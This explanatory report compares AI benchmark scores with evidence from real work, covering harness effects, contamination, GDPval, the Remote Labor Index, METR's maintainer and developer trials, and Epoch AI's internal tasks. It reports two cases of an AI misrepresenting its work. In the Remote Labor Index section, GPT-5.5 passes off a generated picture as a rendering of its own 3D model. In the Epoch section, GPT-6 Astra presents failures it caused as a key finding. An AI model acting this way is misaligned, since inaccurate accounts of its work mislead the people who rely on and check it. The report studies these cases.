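GPT-5.4 gains about 4 points with Codex, while the much smaller nano version gains almost 15. Claude Opus 4.6 is 6 points ahead of GPT-5.4 in the standard harness but 4 points behind by the developers' own figures. A chart that takes each company's figures from its own announcements compares combinations of models and harnesses.

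The largest known effect of this kind for a leading model is the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, published on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. According to ARC Prize, the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The adapter preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next and compresses long histories so that the model can keep using earlier work.

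The standard harness is better for comparing models because all of them get the same software. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous OpenAI model, scored 7.8% with it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared this score with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. That makes the gain look like 92 points, when it was 55 points with the standard harness.

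For comparing models with people, the adapter seems fairer. People who play these games remember what they have tried and why, while a model in the standard harness is like a player whose memory is erased at intervals and who has only a notepad. The adapter lets the model keep its own reasoning, which gives it no information about how to win a game. The higher score also didn't come from spending more on computation, since the run with the adapter cost $19,000 and the standard run cost $26,000.

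ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize described this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize also said it was not claiming the model was AGI.

With either harness, Astra may have outscored the average person, because both of its scores are above the 48% that OpenAI estimated for human testers on the public games. But Astra played a different, unpublished set, so this comparison assumes that people would not do much better on those games. The unpublished games seem harder for models, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on them and 13.3% on the public ones.

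### Gains on new and hidden questions

If most progress came from memorized answers, it should disappear on questions that models haven't seen. The unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games are a good way to test this. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Later in 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%. Some of the rise could come from practice with the format, because developers may have trained their models on similar games, but the models still had to work out the rules of games they hadn't seen.

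The planning tasks provide even clearer evidence, because Corrêa and colleagues had just generated them. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 225 more tasks than GPT-4.1 with normal names and 231 more with random ones. Replacing the familiar words with random names lowered every model's score but did not reduce the gain between these two.

Scores on different tests also rise together, so Ho and colleagues' single capability number predicts most of them fairly well. A leaked answer key or a weak grading program would normally affect only one test. Contamination across all public benchmarks could still make scores rise together, so results on hidden and newly written questions are stronger evidence.

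Contamination can make a curve of scores over time steeper. The longer a test has been public, the more copies of its questions and answers are online, so later models are likely to gain more from them than earlier ones. A flaw that added the same 6 points to every model's score would leave the slope unchanged.

The measured effects of contamination are too small to explain a rise from near zero to over 60%, but they are large enough to change whether a model scores above or below people. On MMMU, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro is 5.6 points above the human baseline, but that lead would disappear if contamination raised its score as much as it may have raised GPT-5.2's on SWE-bench Verified.

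## Whether higher scores go with better results in real work

Models have clearly become better at answering test questions, including previously unpublished ones. But employers and clients want to know whether a model that scores higher, or above the human line, does better on work that nobody has turned into a test. Some researchers collect samples of professional work and ask experts to judge how well models do the same tasks. Others give AI tools to people in their ordinary jobs, or count what those people produce. The studies closest to real work tend to be small or hard to interpret.

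### Work samples with expert judges

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a prospective client. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which, and chose the better one or called a tie.

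The best model in the paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score, 74%, by February 2026. OpenAI has since built a successor to the benchmark with longer assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, but gives no absolute score.

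A model that matched the professionals would score somewhat above 50% on this scale, because a tie counts in the model's favor. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, for a score of 74%. If two equally good experts also tied 14% of the time and split the rest evenly, each would score 57%. Claude Opus 4.1 was therefore slightly below the professionals, and GPT-5.2 Pro was well above them.

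The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, gives a very different impression. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the index from 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for paying clients. The projects include animated advertisements, floor plans and product designs. The average project took a person 29 hours and cost $633. Three evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

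In October 2025, the best AI agent's work passed evaluation on 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%). Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted an eight-minute one.

Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (38 projects) for Claude Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the rise to July 2026 and gives 16.1%, a figure The Decoder also reported.

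Part of this rise comes from a better harness. The first agents had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. The latest ones had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticized their drafts. Some of these improvements were already in place when Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4%, so the extra time and software can't explain the whole increase.

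### Why the two benchmarks disagree

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Professionals devised them | Mostly finished freelance projects |
| Typical output | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, design |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1.7% |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

The GPT-5 row rules out the age of the models as the reason for the gap. Brand and Burnham attribute it partly to the longer projects in the RLI and partly to models being generally weak at working with images, sound and video. Project length now looks like the less important reason. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by human working time, success rates didn't fall as the time increased. This is also why the Center doesn't calculate time horizons from the projects.

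An explanation based on the type of output fits the evidence better. The few projects that models completed in 2025 were mostly audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts. Most benchmarks and most of the developers' effort have also focused on reports and code. By contrast, to make a freelancer's 3D model of a ring, an agent has to use a program it operates poorly, then look at the result and notice that the prongs are wrong.

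Both benchmarks leave out a large part of office work, because their tasks are fully described, allow no questions and require no cooperation with colleagues. To test how much the full descriptions help, Patwardhan and colleagues cut their prompts to an average of 42% of the original length, removing explanations of where to find data in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

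Scores also depend on who or what judges the work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the RLI and adjusted it until its pass rate for four earlier models matched the 3.3% given by human judges. It then passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of the projects and Claude Opus 4.8 on 18.8%, two to three times the rates from human judges. The AI judge still ranked the models almost correctly, but a chart of its scores would have shown a rise from 3% to nearly 19%, while the human judges' scores rose to only about 8%.

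One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests how this happens. For a bathroom redesign, the model delivered an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a rendering of its own crude 3D model. To catch the substitution, a judge must open and inspect the 3D file, which requires the computer skills that the agents lack.

### From a win rate to hours saved

A win rate doesn't tell an employer how much time a model would save. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate this for an expert who lets the model try once, checks the result and does the task alone if it isn't good enough:

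expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

On the 220 tasks, an expert working without AI needs 404 minutes on average, and checking the model's work takes 109. GPT-5 needs about 4.5 minutes and wins 39% of the time. If the expert does the task whenever the model doesn't win, that adds 61% of 404 minutes, or about 246. The expected time is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 246, or about 360 minutes.

| Model | Win rate | Speed of the model alone | Speed with checking and repair |
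|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times the expert's | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

A model that works 90 times as fast as an expert makes the expert only 12% faster. The expert saves time only if the win rate multiplied by the time the expert would need alone (wH) is larger than the time spent running the model and checking its work (M + R). Here, that requires a win rate above about 28%, so a rise from 5% to 25% would look impressive on a chart but save no time. At 74%, the expert would work about 1.85 times as fast. Even if the model always won, checking its work would limit the expert to about 3.6 times the original speed.

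These estimates are rough. An expert can often repair a weak draft instead of starting again, so the real saving may be larger. But the formula doesn't account for serious mistakes that go unnoticed. Experts who reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables rated about 3% of them catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommendations to commit fraud.

The win rates do rise in the order expected from other tests. GPT-5 is far above GPT-4o both in win rate and on the latent capability scale of Ho and colleagues. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) also found broad and mostly gradual improvement in more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. Their roughly 6,000 tasks come from the US government's descriptions of occupations, but include only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt.

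### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified counts a fix as correct if the program passes a set of automated tests. In a real project, a maintainer (someone responsible for the code) also reads the fix and decides whether to merge it. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review 296 AI-written fixes for 95 problems. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written the code.

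Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with their predecessors. When METR showed them 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 68% to express them as a percentage of the human rate. These adjusted rates were on average 24 points below the models' benchmark scores. The maintainers would have turned down about half of the models' fixes that had passed the tests.

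The maintainers rejected some fixes because they ignored the project's standards or were needlessly long, some because they broke other parts of the program, and some because they didn't solve the problem. The opposite error, where a good fix fails the tests, was rare in this sample. METR also showed the maintainers some fixes that had failed the tests, and they found a good one for only 1 of 27 problems.

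The choice of scale also affects this trend. Benchmark scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates on the percent-of-human scale, and 15.5 points a year faster without the division by 68%. METR considers this weak evidence. When only record-setting models are counted, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.

The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer usually revises a fix after the first review. METR therefore doesn't claim that models can't write acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and its main improvement over Claude Opus 4 was in code quality. Later models may have closed more of the gap, but a chart of test results alone couldn't show that.

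### Epoch AI's own jobs

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI staff gave six models tasks that employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results by the same standards as employees' work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it.

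The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

A later round included newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for employees. Two of them were at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the highest general test scores available were not enough for these jobs.

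The choice of tasks makes the models look a little worse than they are. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If researchers remove tasks as soon as a model can do them, the models will always fail the remaining ones. The tasks also come from a single research organization, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of office.

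### Trials in which people use AI

In early 2025 METR ran a randomized trial to measure whether AI makes experienced open-source developers faster. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when they could. Most people had expected a clear gain, because the best models of the time could solve between 40% and 52% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified without help.

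The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. METR (2025) considered this misjudgment a much more reliable finding than the slowdown, which it suspected might not apply to developers in general.

METR (2026) brought back 10 of the developers and recruited 47 others for a second trial, which began in August 2025. They worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
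|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later results suggest a gain, but both intervals include zero. METR considers the results even less reliable than the intervals indicate, because between 30% and 50% of the developers had kept some tasks out of the trial that they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part at all. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably contributed.

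Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for three and doesn't affect the rest. AI saves 1.5 hours, or 15%. If the developer withholds those three tasks from the trial, it shows no saving. METR therefore thinks its results are probably a lower bound on the time AI saves. As the tools improve, it becomes harder to find people who will work without them for a comparison.

Surveys avoid this difficulty, but they rely on self-assessment, which proved inaccurate in the first trial. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The first estimate is for a period when METR had measured a slowdown, though in a different group and for speed instead of value. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgments, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

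Laboratory work resembles the tests less than programming does. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices attempt a series of biology procedures, some with language models and the internet and some with the internet alone. About 5% of those with models and 7% of those without completed the core procedures, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The models were from mid-2025, when AI systems already scored high on written biology tests, but reading a model's answers doesn't give novices the practice they need to handle cells without contaminating them.

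### What developers and firms produce

Field data cover far more people than trials do, but without random assignment it is harder to tell what caused a change. He and colleagues (2026) found that the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, reached 2.09 times its baseline. A proposed change still has to be accepted, and METR's maintainers rejected half of the fixes that passed the tests.

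According to MIT Sloan's account of a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. If both percentages applied to the same developers, they would be doing 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, which is more than twice as much coding per release. The 180% is the largest effect in the study, so the typical ratio is probably lower.

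Demand in freelance markets has changed, but the change is hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance website Upwork, reports that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. This may mean that clients now ask for more ambitious work, but the study doesn't account for the small jobs that clients no longer post because a chatbot does them. OpenAI and Upwork also both profit from a favorable result.

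### Research and large projects

Models that lead the tests have also produced new research results. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the AI commentator Zvi relays the claim that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, one largely by itself.

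Solving an open problem is in one respect better evidence than any benchmark score, because no answer can have leaked into the training data. A proof's validity also doesn't depend on who wrote it. But developers announce the problems their models solve and rarely say how many they tried, so nobody can calculate a success rate. Mathematics also resembles a benchmark more than most work does, because the question is precise and others can check the answer. OpenAI warned that the results without computer-checkable proofs could contain errors.

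In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research in which success is less clear-cut. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that an agent can write and run every experiment and still not produce research that specialists accept.

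Large software projects provide another kind of evidence. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that, according to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 built a working operating system in eight days, starting from an empty folder and coordinating over 1,000 copies of itself or helper agents. The system starts up on a laptop and has a login screen, an installer and permanent storage. Fable 5.2 had also just scored 69.9% on a difficult programming benchmark, up from its predecessor's 56.3%, so in this case a higher score accompanied a striking product. However, Anthropic chose the project and described the outcome, and a prototype has no users who depend on it.

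The port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust is closer to ordinary work because many people rely on the software. But a port is also unusually well specified, since the old version serves as an answer key whenever it is unclear what the new one should do. Success at it supports the view that coding scores carry over to large, well-defined projects, but it is weaker evidence of skill at deciding what to build.

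Informal trials by experienced users suggest that general scores don't capture some differences between models. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from One Useful Thing, describes asking Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a game console. On its first attempt, the model worked out how to control the lights and knob without public instructions and wrote six games. But the article also reports areas where the model did much worse than human experts.

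GPT-6.2 Astra scores almost the same as Fable 5.2 on one widely used index when neither runs at its most expensive setting. But in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi writes that Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to understand what the user wanted, and that most user feedback was negative. This is one commentator's impression, but few benchmarks would detect the fault, because their questions leave little doubt about what the tester wants.

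### Revenue

Customers pay for AI because they expect it to be useful, and they have paid more as scores have risen. Between late 2024 and September 2026, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from about 142 to 167. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News (2026), and The Business Times (2026) reported over $40 billion in August 2026.

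So many customers probably wouldn't keep paying for tools that did nothing for them. But revenue and scores both rise every year, so they would be strongly correlated even if neither affected the other. Revenue also depends on prices, the supply of computing power and firms that buy AI before they know whether it helps. In the METR trial, developers felt faster while working more slowly, so even satisfied users may be wrong about the benefit. A better test would track what customers do when one company's models overtake another's on an index.

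### Three explanations for the gap

Models can score high on tests but produce modest results in real work because the tests leave out parts of the job, because organizations are slow to change how they work, or because the studies used older models than the charts do. If old models are the reason, the gap will shrink when somebody repeats the study with newer ones, but better models alone won't close a gap caused by slow organizational change.

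The maintainer study is the best evidence that tests leave out parts of the job. It compared two verdicts on the same fixes, so neither the age of the models nor the need for companies to reorganize can explain the gap between them. Epoch AI's trials show that the problem remained in late 2026, when the models with the highest general scores still fell short of the standard for employees. One of the missing parts is finding out what the task requires, as the shortened GDPval prompts show.

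Much of the difference between early and recent results comes from the older models used in the early ones. The best measured RLI score is now six times the first score of 2.5%. In METR's first trial, 16 developers took 19% longer on their tasks with AI. The 10 who returned for the second trial appeared to save 18% of their time, but the selection of developers and tasks makes the size of the change uncertain. Trial results are especially likely to be out of date because recruiting people, running the study and publishing the results can take longer than the interval between model releases.

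The effect of slow organizations is the hardest to isolate. Demirer and colleagues' figures are consistent with writing code having become much faster while reviewing, testing and approving it has not. The same pattern follows from the GDPval formula, because checking time limits the gain however good the model is. But the extra code might be too poor to release, in which case the tests don't measure some part of its quality. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to find out what happens to the changes that never reach a release. If reviewers reject them, the models need to write better code, but if sound changes are waiting in a long queue, the firm needs more reviewers or a faster way to check them.
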